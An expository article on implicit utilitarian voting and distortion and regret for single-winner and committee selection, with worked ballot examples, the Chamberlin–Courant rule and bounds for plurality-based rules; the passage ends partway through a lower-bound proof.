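# Utilitarian voting rules for choosing a set of alternatives, and what they show about aggregating preferences

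## How can a vote aim at total utility when ballots only rank?

Implicit utilitarian voting is an approach to designing voting rules that aim for high total utility when voters rank the options without stating how much they value each one. The designer assumes that each ranking reflects numerical utilities, and judges a rule by how close its choice comes to the greatest total utility. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed the underlying model in 2006. In *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting* (2017), Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues named the approach and extended it from picking one winner to picking a set, such as a shortlist. Researchers have since applied the same analysis to language models trained on human comparisons, because people who choose between two answers also don't state how strongly they prefer one.

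The approach belongs to social choice theory, the study of how a group can reach a decision from its members' preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in the 18th century, and credits its growth in the 20th century to Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black.

Each of n voters ranks all m *alternatives* from best to worst. The alternatives may be candidates for office, budgets, films or job applicants. The list of all n rankings is a *profile*, and a *voting rule* is a function that assigns an outcome to every possible profile. A *deterministic rule* returns a single outcome, while a *randomized rule* returns a lottery over outcomes.

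### Three ways to count the same ballots

Suppose eleven voters rank three alternatives, a, b and c, as follows.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | a | b | c |
| 4 | b | c | a |
| 2 | c | a | b |

The simplest way to count the ballots is *plurality*, which nearly all political elections use, according to Procaccia's *Computational Voting Theory* (2008). Each voter gives one point to her top alternative, and the alternative with the most points wins. Here a has 5 points, b has 4 and c has 2, so a wins.

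The *Borda* rule takes the lower places into account. An alternative earns m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place, and so on down to 0 for last place. With three alternatives the points are 2, 1 and 0. Alternative a gets 5 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 12 points, b gets 4 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 13, and c gets 2 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 8, so b now wins. An alternative's points on a ballot also equal the number of alternatives it beats on that ballot. Dividing its total by the maximum possible, 22 here, gives its *Borda score*, the average share of comparisons it wins. The score is about 0.55 for a, 0.59 for b and 0.36 for c.

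*Pairwise majority* compares alternatives two at a time and favors the one that more voters prefer. Of the eleven voters, seven prefer a to b and nine prefer b to c, but six prefer c to a. Whichever alternative the group picks, a majority would rather have another one. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who discovered it in 1785. Each voter's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the rankings are combined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) shows the cycle with just three voters, one for each of the rankings in the table. On that smaller profile, plurality and Borda also fail to pick a winner, since both end in a three-way tie.

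### Arrow's theorem and the turn to measurable aims

Condorcet and Borda each studied particular procedures. Kenneth Arrow started in 1951 from the other end: he wrote down properties that one might want a procedure to have, and asked which procedures have them. His procedures take a profile and return a group ordering of all the alternatives. In plain words, he required the following:

- The procedure must work for any combination of individual rankings.
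- It must return a genuine ordering from better to worse, perhaps with ties, but never a cycle.
- If every voter prefers x to y, the group ordering must put x above y.
- There must be no dictator, meaning a voter whose strict preferences the group ordering always follows.
- The group's ordering of x and y may depend only on how the voters order x and y, and not on where they place some further alternative z.

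Arrow proved that, with at least two voters and at least three alternatives, no procedure meets all of these conditions.

On the eleven ballots, pairwise majority breaks the second condition because it produces a cycle. The Borda rule breaks the last condition. Suppose the four voters who rank b, c, a swap their lower two choices and submit b, a, c instead. No voter has changed her opinion on a versus b, but a rises from 12 points to 16 while b stays at 13, so the Borda rule now puts a above b.

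The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some people follow the political scientist William Riker in concluding from Arrow's theorem that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Others think Arrow's conditions are too demanding. Arrow himself regarded them as value judgments and recognized that satisfying all of them is not always desirable.

Researchers in computational social choice, a field that combines economics and computer science, often take another approach. Shah (2020) pointed out in a tutorial that a rule either has a desirable property or lacks it. Once an impossibility theorem shows that no rule can have all the desired properties, a list of properties gives no obvious way to tell a slightly deficient rule from a badly deficient one. Caragiannis and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a quantity that the group wants to be large, then designing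 the rule that does best by that quantity. *Metric Distortion of Social Welfare Functions* (2026) treats this quantitative approach as a complement to the study of properties, which seems right. Arrow's theorem still applies to any procedure that turns rankings into a group ordering, but the quantitative approach makes it possible to compare rules that each lack some desirable property.

### What a ranking leaves out

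Implicit utilitarian voting aims to maximize the sum of the voters' utilities, but ranked ballots give only *ordinal* information, which is the order of the alternatives. *Cardinal* information also includes the strength of preferences, usually as a number for each alternative. Two voters who both rank a before b before c submit the same ballot, even if one would be delighted with a and miserable with b or c while the other barely distinguishes among the three.

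Arrow admitted only ordinal information because he held that adding one person's utility to another's makes no sense, even if strengths of preference exist and can be measured. Implicit utilitarian voting keeps his ordinal ballots but rejects his reason for them. In *Optimal social choice functions*, Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015) explicitly assume that people have cardinal utilities, that these can be compared between people, and that maximizing their sum is the right goal. They grant that these assumptions fail in some settings but consider them reasonable enough in others, such as recommending products to a group.

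A rule that aims at total utility could ask voters for their utilities, as range voting does by having them score each alternative on a fixed scale, say from 1 to 10. The usual argument for asking for rankings instead is that they are easier to produce. Boutilier and colleagues cite findings from psychology and behavioral economics that people struggle to put exact values on alternatives, while most can compare and order them much more easily. Everyday choices also reveal orderings without any ballot, as when someone picks one film over another. In *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) raise the possibility that a voter may not know her own exact utilities. A ranking also keeps the strength of her preferences private.

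The argument is different when the voters are computer programs, which were the original motive for the 2006 work. Programs can calculate exact utilities, so the concern is how much they must communicate. *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication* (Caragiannis and Procaccia, 2010) gives the example of rovers on Mars that must agree on one of a million joint plans. A rover that scored every plan from one to a million would have to transmit about 20 million bits, while a plurality vote, which names only one favorite, would take 20 bits. A complete ranking would still take over 18 million bits, so the case for full rankings rests mainly on the effort they save human voters.

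### Latent utilities, distortion and regret

In the model of Procaccia and Rosenschein, each voter i has a number u_i(x) for every alternative x, which expresses how much she values it. This number is called a *latent utility* because the voting rule never receives it. The voter ranks the alternatives from highest to lowest utility, so that, as Caragiannis and Procaccia explain, the alternative in third place is the one with the third-highest utility. Utilities are *consistent* with a ranking if no alternative has a higher utility than one ranked above it. A voter who values two alternatives equally may list them in either order.

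Most work in this line also assumes *unit-sum utilities*, meaning that no utility is negative and each voter's utilities over all m alternatives add up to 1. This keeps a voter with very large utilities from outweighing everyone else, though whether it does so fairly is debatable. A voter who ranks a above b above c could have utilities (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) or (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), but not (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), which would put b on top.

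The *social welfare* of an outcome is the sum of all voters' utilities for it. For a single alternative x,

sw(x, u) = u_1(x) + u_2(x) + … + u_n(x),

where u stands for the utilities of all the voters together. If the designer knew u, the problem would be trivial: add up the columns and take the largest. She knows only the profile, written σ, and many different u are consistent with it. The model deals with this by taking the worst case.

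*Distortion* measures the worst case as a ratio. Let f be a voting rule, f(σ) the outcome it returns on the profile σ, and best(u) the greatest social welfare that any permitted outcome reaches under u. Then

dist(f, σ) = the maximum, over all u consistent with σ, of best(u) / sw(f(σ), u).

A distortion of 1 means that the chosen outcome is always worth as much to the group as the best one. A distortion of 3 means that the best outcome may be worth up to three times as much to the group as the chosen one. The distortion is infinite if the chosen outcome may be worth nothing while another is worth something.

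*Regret* measures the worst case as a difference, averaged over the voters:

reg(f, σ) = (1/n) × the maximum, over all u consistent with σ, of best(u) − sw(f(σ), u).

A regret of 0 is perfect. For a randomized rule, both formulas use the expected social welfare of the lottery in place of sw(f(σ), u). A rule's overall score is its largest distortion, or its largest regret, over all profiles.

The ratio and the loss per voter can disagree sharply. Suppose there are 100 voters and 100 alternatives, each voter's utilities add up to 1, and the best alternative has a social welfare of 2 while the chosen one has 0.02. The ratio is 100, which looks disastrous, but the loss per voter is about 0.02. Ratios magnify failures when even the best alternative does little for most people. Whether that is a defect depends on what one wants from the rule, and partly on how the measures behave on ordinary ballots.

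Procaccia and Rosenschein used distortion to compare existing voting rules. Boutilier and colleagues then looked for the rule that minimizes it on every profile. Caragiannis and colleagues later added regret, an idea long used in decision theory and machine learning. The basic definition of distortion has hardly changed since, but it is now applied to different problems. *Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) applies the same ratio to hiring, where applicants arrive one at a time and a panel must decide after each interview whether to keep its current choice or switch for good.

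### Two voters who disagree

The smallest interesting election has two alternatives and two voters, one who ranks a above b and one who ranks b above a. Because each voter's utilities add up to 1, a single number describes each of them. Let x be the utility that voter 1 has for a. It can be anything from 1/2 to 1, and she has 1 − x for b. Let y be the utility that voter 2 has for b, again anything from 1/2 to 1, which leaves 1 − y for a. Adding up gives

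sw(a) = x + (1 − y) = 1 + (x − y)

sw(b) = (1 − x) + y = 1 − (x − y).

So a is the better choice exactly when x is greater than y, that is, when voter 1 cares more about getting her way than voter 2 does. The ballots are the same whatever x and y may be. The extremes look like this:

| Voter 1's utilities for a and b | Voter 2's utilities for a and b | Welfare of a | Welfare of b |
|---|---|---|---|
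| 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |

Suppose the rule picks a. The worst case is then the bottom row, where voter 1 is indifferent and voter 2 values b at 1 and a at 0. The best outcome is worth 3/2 and the chosen one 1/2, so the distortion is 3 and the regret is (3/2 − 1/2)/2 = 1/2. If the rule picks b, the worst case is the top row, with the same figures. No deterministic rule can do better on these ballots, because they don't show how strongly each voter prefers their first choice. A coin toss does somewhat better in expectation, since a and b together are always worth 2 and the toss is worth 1 on average.

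Adding voters does not remove the difficulty. Anshelevich and colleagues give the same example with n voters split evenly between the two rankings. If those who favor the winner are nearly indifferent and the others care intensely, the winner's total utility is about n/4 and the loser's is about 3n/4, which is again a factor of 3.

The example also shows why the unit-sum assumption matters. Without it, voter 2 might value b at a million while voter 1 values a at 1, or the other way around, and neither choice would come with any guarantee.

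The worst cases in the table involve only indifference and all-or-nothing preferences, and *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this pattern. For any profile and any choice of alternative, fixed or drawn by lottery, there is a worst case in which each voter has utility 1/r for each of her top r alternatives and zero for the rest, where r may differ between voters. This is because every set of unit-sum utilities that fits a ranking is a weighted average of these simple ones. For example, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) = 0.2 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.2 × (1/2, 1/2, 0) + 0.6 × (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). For a fixed distortion d, finding the worst case means maximizing the welfare of a rival alternative minus d times the welfare of the chosen one. That expression is linear in the utilities, so its value at a weighted average of simple cases is the weighted average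 of its values at those cases. A weighted average can't exceed the largest value averaged, so the maximum occurs at one of the simple cases.

We can now do the calculation by hand for the eleven voters. Suppose the rule picks a, but b has the higher total utility. The five voters who rank a first must have utility of at least 1/3 for a, and the ratio of b's total to a's is largest when they have exactly 1/3 for every alternative. The four who rank b first may have 1 for b and 0 for a. The two who rank c first may have 1 for c, which adds nothing to either total. Then a's total is 5/3 and b's is 5/3 + 4 = 17/3, a ratio of 3.4. Comparing a with c happens to give the same worst-case ratio. Similar calculations give the worst-case ratios for picking b or c.

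| Alternative | Which rule picks it | Distortion | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | plurality | 3.4 | 0.36 |
| b | Borda | 5.5 | 0.55 |
| c | neither | 10.75 | 0.59 |

Pairwise majority gave no answer on this profile, but minimizing distortion and minimizing regret both select a, even though a majority of voters prefer c to a. Plurality's success on a single made-up example is only weak evidence for the rule. The possible loss from choosing a is also large, since a distortion of 3.4 means the ballots can't rule out that b or c is worth more than three times as much to the group as a. Every other deterministic choice has a larger possible loss by either measure.

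### When one winner is not enough

Many decisions require choosing several alternatives at once. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris, 2026) mentions electing representatives, shortlisting job applicants and choosing varied items for a page of recommendations or search results. A city may have money for several projects from a long list of proposals. Caragiannis and colleagues describe a group of coworkers who want to choose restaurants for their next four lunches. In each case the outcome is a *committee*, a set of exactly k alternatives, which need not be people.

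The definitions of distortion and regret carry over with little change. The permitted outcomes are now the committees of size k, and best(u) is the greatest social welfare that any of them reaches. Voters still rank single restaurants, since nobody could reasonably rank the 4,845 possible committees for 20 restaurants and four lunches. But the latent utilities in the model are also for single restaurants, while the total to be maximized is the sum of each voter's utility for all four together. A diner who loves one of the four and dislikes the rest might consider the set a success or a failure, depending on whether she plans to come to every lunch.

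## What does a voter gain from a chosen set?

Even if the designer knows each voter's exact utility for every candidate, she can't say which committee is best without assuming how a voter's utilities for the members combine into a utility for the whole committee.

Under *additive utility*, a voter's utility for a committee is the sum of her utilities for its members. Under *best-representative utility*, it is her utility for her favorite member. For a committee S,

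additive: u_i(S) = the sum of u_i(x) over all x in S

best-representative: u_i(S) = the largest u_i(x) over all x in S.

If a diner values the four chosen restaurants at 0.4, 0.1, 0.05 and 0, the set is worth 0.55 to her by the first definition, which adds the values, and 0.4 by the second, which counts only the highest. When only one alternative is chosen (k = 1), the two definitions give the same value. Caragiannis and colleagues use the second, called best-representative utility, though they acknowledge that other definitions describe some decisions more accurately.

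### The Chamberlin–Courant rule

Best-representative utility comes from the theory of parliaments. In *Representative Deliberations and Representative Decisions*, Chamberlin and Courant (1983) argued that proportional representation is distinctive because it is concerned with who takes part in an assembly's deliberations as well as what the assembly decides. On this view, a voter wants someone in the assembly who would act as she would. Her representative is therefore the member she ranks highest, and the other members don't affect how well the committee represents her.

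The *Chamberlin–Courant rule* turns this idea into points. Each voter gives a committee the Borda points of its member that she ranks highest, and the committee with the most points wins. Faliszewski, Skowron and colleagues (2017), in *Multiwinner Voting*, illustrate the rule with six voters who choose two of five alternatives:

| Voter | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d, e |
| 2 | e, a, b, d, c |
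| 3 | d, a, b, c, e |
| 4 | c, b, d, e, a |
| 5 | c, b, e, a, d |
| 6 | b, c, d, e, a |

The Borda totals are 17 for b, 14 for c, 11 for a, 10 for d and 8 for e. Adding up the points of all members would therefore select b and c. The Chamberlin–Courant rule selects a and c, with 21 points against 19 for b and c. Voters 1, 2 and 3 have a as their representative, and the others have c. The rule leaves out b, despite its having the highest Borda total, because every voter ranks b fairly high but only one ranks it first.

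### Five coworkers and five lunches

Caragiannis and colleagues also favor best-representative utility because it alleviates what they call the "tyranny of the majority". They mention that when five voters choose five alternatives, additive utility could lead to a set that only three of them want. For example, suppose five coworkers choose five restaurants from five noodle bars and five pizzerias. Three of them like only noodles and two like only pizza. Each has a different favorite restaurant, for which her utility is 0.28. Her utility is 0.18 for each of the other four restaurants of the same type and 0 for the rest.

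Under additive utility we can score each restaurant separately. A noodle bar that is someone's favorite scores 0.28 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.64, and each of the other two noodle bars scores 3 × 0.18 = 0.54. The most popular pizzerias score 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.46, so all five lunches go to noodle bars. The noodle lovers get utility 1 each and the pizza lovers get nothing.

Under best-representative utility, a noodle lover gains nothing from a second noodle bar once her favorite is on the list. The best committee is the five favorites (three noodle bars and two pizzerias), with a social welfare of 5 × 0.28 = 1.40. Five noodle bars would give 3 × 0.28 = 0.84.

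*Top-r utility* lies between these definitions. It is the sum of a voter's utilities for the r members she values most. The table shows the social welfare of three committees, each made up of the most popular restaurants of either type.

| Members that count for each voter | 5 noodle bars | 4 noodle bars, 1 pizzeria | 3 noodle bars, 2 pizzerias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best one | 0.84 | 1.30 | 1.40 |
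| Best two | 1.38 | 1.84 | 2.30 |
| Best three | 1.92 | 2.38 | 2.84 |
| Best four | 2.46 | 2.92 | 2.84 |
| All five | 3.00 | 2.92 | 2.84 |

The majority takes a fourth lunch when four lunches count toward each voter's utility, and the fifth only when all five count. But the majority doesn't always take everything under additive utility. If each coworker had utility 0.4 for her favorite and 0.15 for each of the other four, the less popular noodle bars would total 0.45 each and the pizza lovers' favorites 0.55 each, so additive utility would also select the five favorites. A majority dominates the chosen set when its members also care a good deal about their lower choices.

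Best-representative utility also protects minorities only to a limited extent. It ensures that every voter's favorite is on the list only if the committee has room for all the favorites, as it does here. With a hundred voters and five places, some voters will usually get only a lower choice.

### From ordered weights to norms

Top-r utility counts a member either fully or not at all. An *ordered weighted average* can instead give gradually less weight to the members a voter values less. It is the sum of the voter's utilities for the members, sorted from highest to lowest and multiplied by weights w_1, w_2, …, w_k in that order. The weights (1, 0, …, 0) give best-representative utility and (1, 1, …, 1) give additive utility.

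Skowron, Faliszewski and Lang (2014), in *Finding a Collective Set of Items*, derived such weights from assumptions about how people use the chosen items. Suppose an airline loads k films, and a passenger is equally likely to watch any number of them from 0 to k, starting with her favorite. She then watches her i-th favorite with probability (k − i + 1)/(k + 1), so for five films the weights are in the proportions 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Or suppose a library subscribes to k journals, each independently on the shelf with probability p, and a reader takes her favorite of those available. She reads her i-th favorite with probability p(1 − p)^(i − 1), so each weight is 1 − p times the previous one.

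Latifian and colleagues bring these definitions into a common framework, which they use to study ballots that reveal something about strength of preference. They write a voter's utilities as a list of m numbers, with 0 for every alternative outside the committee, and measure the list with a *norm*, a generalization of the length of a vector. The norm has to meet these conditions:

- A committee is worth 0 to a voter exactly when she values every member at 0.
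- A higher utility for some member never makes the committee worth less to her.
- Only the utilities count, regardless of which member has which.
- Multiplying all her utilities by the same positive number multiplies the committee's worth by that number.
- If we split her list into two lists that add up to it, the worth of the whole is at most the worth of the two parts together. This is the *triangle inequality*.
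- If she values only one member, the committee is worth exactly her utility for that member.

Additive, best-representative and top-r utility all meet these conditions. So do Euclidean length and ordered weighted averages whose first weight is 1 and whose weights never increase. A committee whose two members give a voter utilities of 0.4 and 0.3 is worth 0.7 to that voter under additive utility, 0.4 under best-representative utility and √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 under Euclidean length.

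Any norm of this kind gives a value between the best-representative utility and the additive utility. Setting the utilities of all members except the favorite to 0 can't raise the value, and it leaves the best-representative utility. For the upper bound, we can write the list as a sum of lists that each keep one member's utility and set the others to 0. By the triangle inequality, the value of the whole list is at most the sum of the values of these lists, which is the additive utility.

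This range leaves out some plausible cases. Skowron and colleagues mention someone who fears that her family will make her watch the worst film available. A single worthless film makes the whole selection worthless to her, which violates the first condition. A bridge and the road leading to it may be worth more together than the sum of their separate values, which violates the triangle inequality.

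The third condition is also restrictive, because it ignores what the members are. If a resident values a playground, a second playground and a library at 0.2 each, any norm must treat the two playgrounds as equal to one playground and the library. *Submodular Participatory Budgeting* (Yuan and Tang, 2024) uses playgrounds to argue against additive utility, since two in the same neighborhood needn't be twice as useful as one. It instead assumes *submodular* utility, which means that a project adds at least as much to a set of projects as to any larger set containing that set. Best-representative utility is a special case. This model lets the second playground add less than the library, but it also excludes projects that reinforce each other. It makes the meaning of a ranking less obvious too, because a resident could rank projects by the value each has on its own or by what each adds to those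 she has already listed.

### Which assumption fits which decision?

Best-representative utility suits recommendations when each person will use only one option, such as one film on a flight. It would also suit a small set of language models from which each user picks one. Faliszewski and colleagues point out that a diverse selection should then include at most one of two similar options. But when a panel of experts shortlists applicants for interviews, it makes sense to score each applicant separately and add up the scores, because two nearly identical strong applicants should normally both be on the list.

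For public projects, Latifian and colleagues consider the sum natural when a voter is interested in all of them. That seems right for a list with a park, a library and a bicycle path. It is less convincing for fire stations, which Faliszewski and colleagues also use as an example, because a resident depends mainly on the nearest one. The assumption should therefore fit the projects on the list.

Research on *participatory budgeting*, in which residents vote on how to spend public money, uses several assumptions about what a voter gains. Many cities ask residents only which projects they approve. For such ballots, *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023) lists measures of a resident's satisfaction, including the number of funded projects the resident approved, the total cost of those projects, and whether there is at least one such project. The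 first is a version of additive utility, and the last is a version of best-representative utility.

There is little evidence on which measure is closest to people's actual preferences. Rosenfeld and Talmon (2021), in *What Should We Optimize in Participatory Budgeting?*, asked two groups of 40 Israeli students to spend an apartment building's leftover budget, given lists of the projects that each resident approved. The students chose among five packages, each optimal under a different measure of satisfaction. In the group where the packages maximized the sum of the residents' satisfaction, students chose the package based on the number of approved projects 49% of the time and the one based on having at least one approved project 40.5% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the other group, where the packages maximized the product of the residents' satisfaction,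 the shares were 38.3% and 5.8%. The students were judging what would be appropriate for other people, not reporting what they would gain themselves. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) states that its authors know of no experiment that directly tests what people would gain themselves.

Best-representative utility was first used for electing representatives, but this is also where its neglect of group size is most troubling. Suppose an assembly has ten seats, and 90 voters value each of one party's ten candidates at 0.1, while 10 voters do the same for another party's ten candidates. Once each party has one seat, every voter has a representative worth 0.1 to her. The other eight seats make no difference, so giving nine seats to the small party is as good as giving nine to the large one. *Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods* (2016) finds the same behavior in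 the approval version of the Chamberlin–Courant rule, which does nothing to ensure that even a large party gets more than one seat. Additive utility goes wrong in the other direction and gives the large party all ten seats.

According to Betzler, Slinko and Uhlmann (2011), in *On the Computation of Fully Proportional Representation*, Chamberlin and Courant answered this by suggesting that each member's vote in the assembly should carry a weight equal to the number of voters she represents. Betzler and colleagues explain that Monroe (1995), in *Fully Proportional Representation*, instead insisted on one vote per member, so his rule assigns voters to members in groups of nearly equal size and maximizes satisfaction under that restriction. In the example, this produces a split of nine seats to one.

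Ordered weights can achieve the same result without assigning anyone. With the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a tenth seat for the large party would add 90 × 0.1 × 1/10 = 0.9 to social welfare, while a first seat for the small party would add 10 × 0.1 = 1. For approval ballots, this rule is Proportional Approval Voting. Best-representative utility is therefore a reasonable model of a voice in a debate, but a poor model of power in an assembly that decides by majority vote.

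### Borda points and unknown utilities

The classical Chamberlin–Courant rule and implicit utilitarian voting can both assume that only a voter's favorite member of the chosen set counts, but they get the values of alternatives from different sources. Chamberlin–Courant bases them on each alternative's position on the ballot. With five alternatives, a first choice is worth 4 points and a second choice 3, as if every voter found her second choice three quarters as good as her first. *Subset Selection Based On Multiple Rankings in the Presence of Bias* (Boehmer, Celis and colleagues, 2023) uses such scores to select items from several rankings.

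Implicit utilitarian voting treats utilities as unknown and uses only the limits implied by each voter's ranking. An alternative in position r has utility at most 1/r, because the r − 1 alternatives above it are worth at least as much and the utilities sum to 1. The first choice has utility at least 1/m, since it can't be below the average, but every other alternative may be worth nothing. Under best-representative utility, the position of a voter's highest-ranked member therefore determines the limits for the whole committee. Under additive utility, the lower-ranked members matter too. A committee whose members are ranked second and third could be worth up to 2/3 to the voter, compared with 1/2 if only the favorite member counts.

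The six ballots above show how much social welfare can still vary within these limits. The Chamberlin–Courant rule prefers {a, c} to {b, c} by 21 points to 19. But suppose that voters 1, 4 and 5 are indifferent among all five alternatives, while voters 2, 3 and 6 care only about their first choices. Then {a, c} has a social welfare of 0.6 and {b, c} has 1.6. Now suppose instead that voter 1 cares only about a, voters 2 and 3 divide their utility equally between their top two, and the rest are indifferent. Then {a, c} has 2.6 and {b, c} has 0.6. These two cases give the largest ratios the ballots allow between the two committees. If the group picks {a, c}, then {b, c} could have up to about 2.7 times as much social welfare, and if it picks {b, c}, then {a, c} could have up to about 4.3 times as much.

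## How much utility can a deterministic rule lose?

To find a committee's distortion or regret, we compare it with every committee of the same size, each time under the utilities that most favor the rival. Caragiannis and colleagues reduced this search to a short calculation that uses only the ballots, assuming unit-sum utilities and best-representative utility.

### The worst utilities for a committee

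Suppose a rule chooses the committee T, and we want to know how much better a rival committee S could be. A voter prefers S to T if she ranks some member of S above every member of T. Each voter then falls into one of three groups:

- Some voters prefer S to T. If such a voter's highest-ranked member of S is in position r, the worst case gives her utility 1/r for each of her top r alternatives and 0 for the rest. S is then worth 1/r to her, which is the most it can be, and T is worth 0.
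- Some voters have a member of T as their first choice. S can't be worth more to such a voter than T, so the worst case is that the two are worth the same. T is worth at least 1/m to her, and exactly 1/m if she values all m alternatives equally.
- For the remaining voters, the first choice is in neither committee, and T is at least as good as S. In the worst case such a voter cares only about her first choice, and both committees are worth 0 to her.

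Only the first group contributes to the difference between S and T. If σ_i(S) stands for the position of voter i's highest-ranked member of S, then

reg(T) = (1/n) × the maximum, over all committees S of size k, of the sum of 1/σ_i(S) over the voters i who prefer S to T.

Distortion also depends on how much T is worth. The *plurality score* of an alternative is the number of voters who rank it first, and the plurality score of a committee, plu(T), is the total for its members. In the worst case T is worth 1/m to each of these plu(T) voters and nothing to anyone else, so its social welfare is plu(T)/m. The strongest rival has the same amount plus n × reg(T). Dividing the second total by the first gives

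dist(T) = 1 + m × n × reg(T) / plu(T).

No other utilities consistent with the ballots produce a larger ratio. T already has the lowest social welfare that the ballots allow, so a larger ratio would require a higher total for S. The increase can't come from voters in the first group, because S is already worth as much to them as it can be. For everyone else, T is worth at least as much as S, so any increase for S brings at least the same increase for T. This lowers the ratio, because adding the same amount to the top and bottom of a fraction greater than 1 makes it smaller. For example, 7/1 becomes 8/2 = 4.

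In the earlier example, four of the eleven voters prefer b to a and five rank a first, so the formulas again give a regret of 4/11 and a distortion of 1 + 3 × 4/5 = 3.4 for choosing a.

### Ten voters and two places

For an example with committees, suppose ten voters choose two of four alternatives.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | d | b | c |
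| 2 | b | d | c | a |
| 4 | c | d | a | b |

Eight voters have their first choice in the committee {a, c}, so they can't prefer any rival. The other two rank b first, and a rival that includes b gains 1 from each of them. The regret is 2/10 = 0.2 and the distortion is 1 + 4 × 2/8 = 2. In the worst case, the eight are indifferent among all four alternatives and the two care only about b, so {a, c} has a social welfare of 8 × 1/4 = 2 and {a, b} has 2 + 2 = 4.

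The committee {c, d} contains the first choice of only four voters. Its strongest rival is {a, b}, which gains 1 from each of the other six. The regret is 0.6 and the distortion is 1 + 4 × 6/4 = 7.

| Committee | Plurality score | Regret | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, c} | 8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| {a, b} | 6 | 0.4 | 3.67 |
| {b, c} | 6 | 0.4 | 3.67 |
| {a, d} | 4 | 0.6 | 7 |
| {c, d} | 4 | 0.6 | 7 |
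| {b, d} | 2 | 0.8 | 17 |

In this example, the regret is the share of voters whose first choice is missing, because a rival set with two places can include all the missing favorites. When there are more missing favorites than places, lower positions in the rankings also matter.

The *distortion-minimizing rule* chooses the committee with the smallest distortion on the given profile, and the *regret-minimizing rule* chooses the one with the smallest regret. Both choose {a, c} here. They can disagree on other profiles, because minimizing distortion means minimizing regret divided by the plurality score, which gives extra weight to first choices. Each rule is optimal on every profile by its own measure, so it matches any guarantee that another deterministic rule achieves by that measure. Computing either rule is hard when there are many possible committees.

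### A second choice that everyone shares

All ten voters rank d second. It has the highest Borda total, with 20 points against 16 for a, 14 for c and 10 for b. It also wins every pairwise vote, by 6 to 4 against a and c and by 8 to 2 against b. If the group had to choose one alternative, many people would consider d the obvious compromise.

But d has unbounded distortion. Nobody ranks it first, so if every voter cares only about her first choice, d is worth nothing to anyone, while a is worth 4. In the formula, the plurality score in the denominator is 0. The same is true for a committee of any size that contains nobody's first choice. Distortion is finite if the committee includes at least one voter's first choice, so the distortion-minimizing rule never chooses a committee without one.

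Alternative d does better on regret than on distortion. Choosing d has a regret of 0.4, since the strongest rival gains 1 from each of four voters. Choosing c also has a regret of 0.4, but its distortion is only 5. Six voters prefer d to c, but they add only 3 to d's total as a rival, because they rank d second and it could be worth at most 1/2 to each of them.

Caragiannis and colleagues compare the regret-minimizing rule for one winner to the classical *maximin* rule. For each alternative, maximin counts the voters who prefer its strongest opponent, and it chooses the alternative with the smallest count. It would choose d, because at most four voters prefer any one opponent to d, while six prefer d to c. The regret-minimizing rule weights each of these voters by 1 divided by the opponent's position on that voter's ballot.

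Minimizing regret and minimizing distortion can lead to different choices. Suppose ten friends choose one of eleven films. Each has a different favorite, and all of them rank the eleventh film second. If they choose the shared second choice, any other film could have at most 1 more in total utility, from the one person who ranks it first, so the regret is 1/10 = 0.1. If they choose someone's favorite instead, the shared second choice could be worth 1/2 to each of the other nine friends, so the regret is 4.5/10 = 0.45. The favorite has a distortion of 1 + 11 × 4.5/1 = 50.5, while the shared second choice has infinite distortion, so the distortion-minimizing rule would choose one person's favorite.

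That seems a poor recommendation for a film night. The distortion is infinite when each friend cares only about her own favorite. The shared second choice is then worth 0 to the group of ten, but even the best film is worth only 1, because it pleases only one person.

### Choosing the most popular first choices

Caragiannis and colleagues determined how large the distortion of a good rule can be by using a simple rule that chooses the k alternatives with the highest plurality scores.

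The plurality scores of all m alternatives add up to n, so their average is n/m, and the k highest scores must add up to at least k × n/m. Call their total P. The P voters whose first choice is on the committee can't prefer any rival. Each of the other n − P voters adds at most 1 to a rival's advantage, so n times the regret is at most n − P. By the formula, the distortion is at most

1 + m × (n − P)/P = 1 + m × (n/P − 1).

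Since P is at least k × n/m, the fraction n/P is at most m/k. The distortion is therefore at most

1 + m × (m/k − 1) = 1 + m(m − k)/k.

For a single winner this is 1 + m(m − 1), which is of order m². Caragiannis and Procaccia had earlier explained the two factors of m. Only n/m voters might rank a plurality winner first, and each of them might value it at only 1/m, so its social welfare might be as low as n/m². No alternative can be worth more than n, so the ratio is at most m². With 100 alternatives, for example, only 1% of voters might rank the winner first, and they might each value it at only 0.01.

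No deterministic rule can do fundamentally better. Anshelevich and colleagues sketch a proof for one winner. Let m − 2 alternatives share the first places equally, and let the other two, y and z, each take half of the second places. Choosing y or z gives unbounded distortion. Suppose the rule chooses one of the others, x, and the voters who rank x first all rank y second. Then x has a plurality score of n/(m − 2), while n/2 voters rank z second and prefer it to x. Each of them adds 1/2 to the advantage of z, or n/4 in total, so the distortion is at least

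1 + m × (n/4) / (n/(m − 2)) = 1 + m(m − 2)/4.

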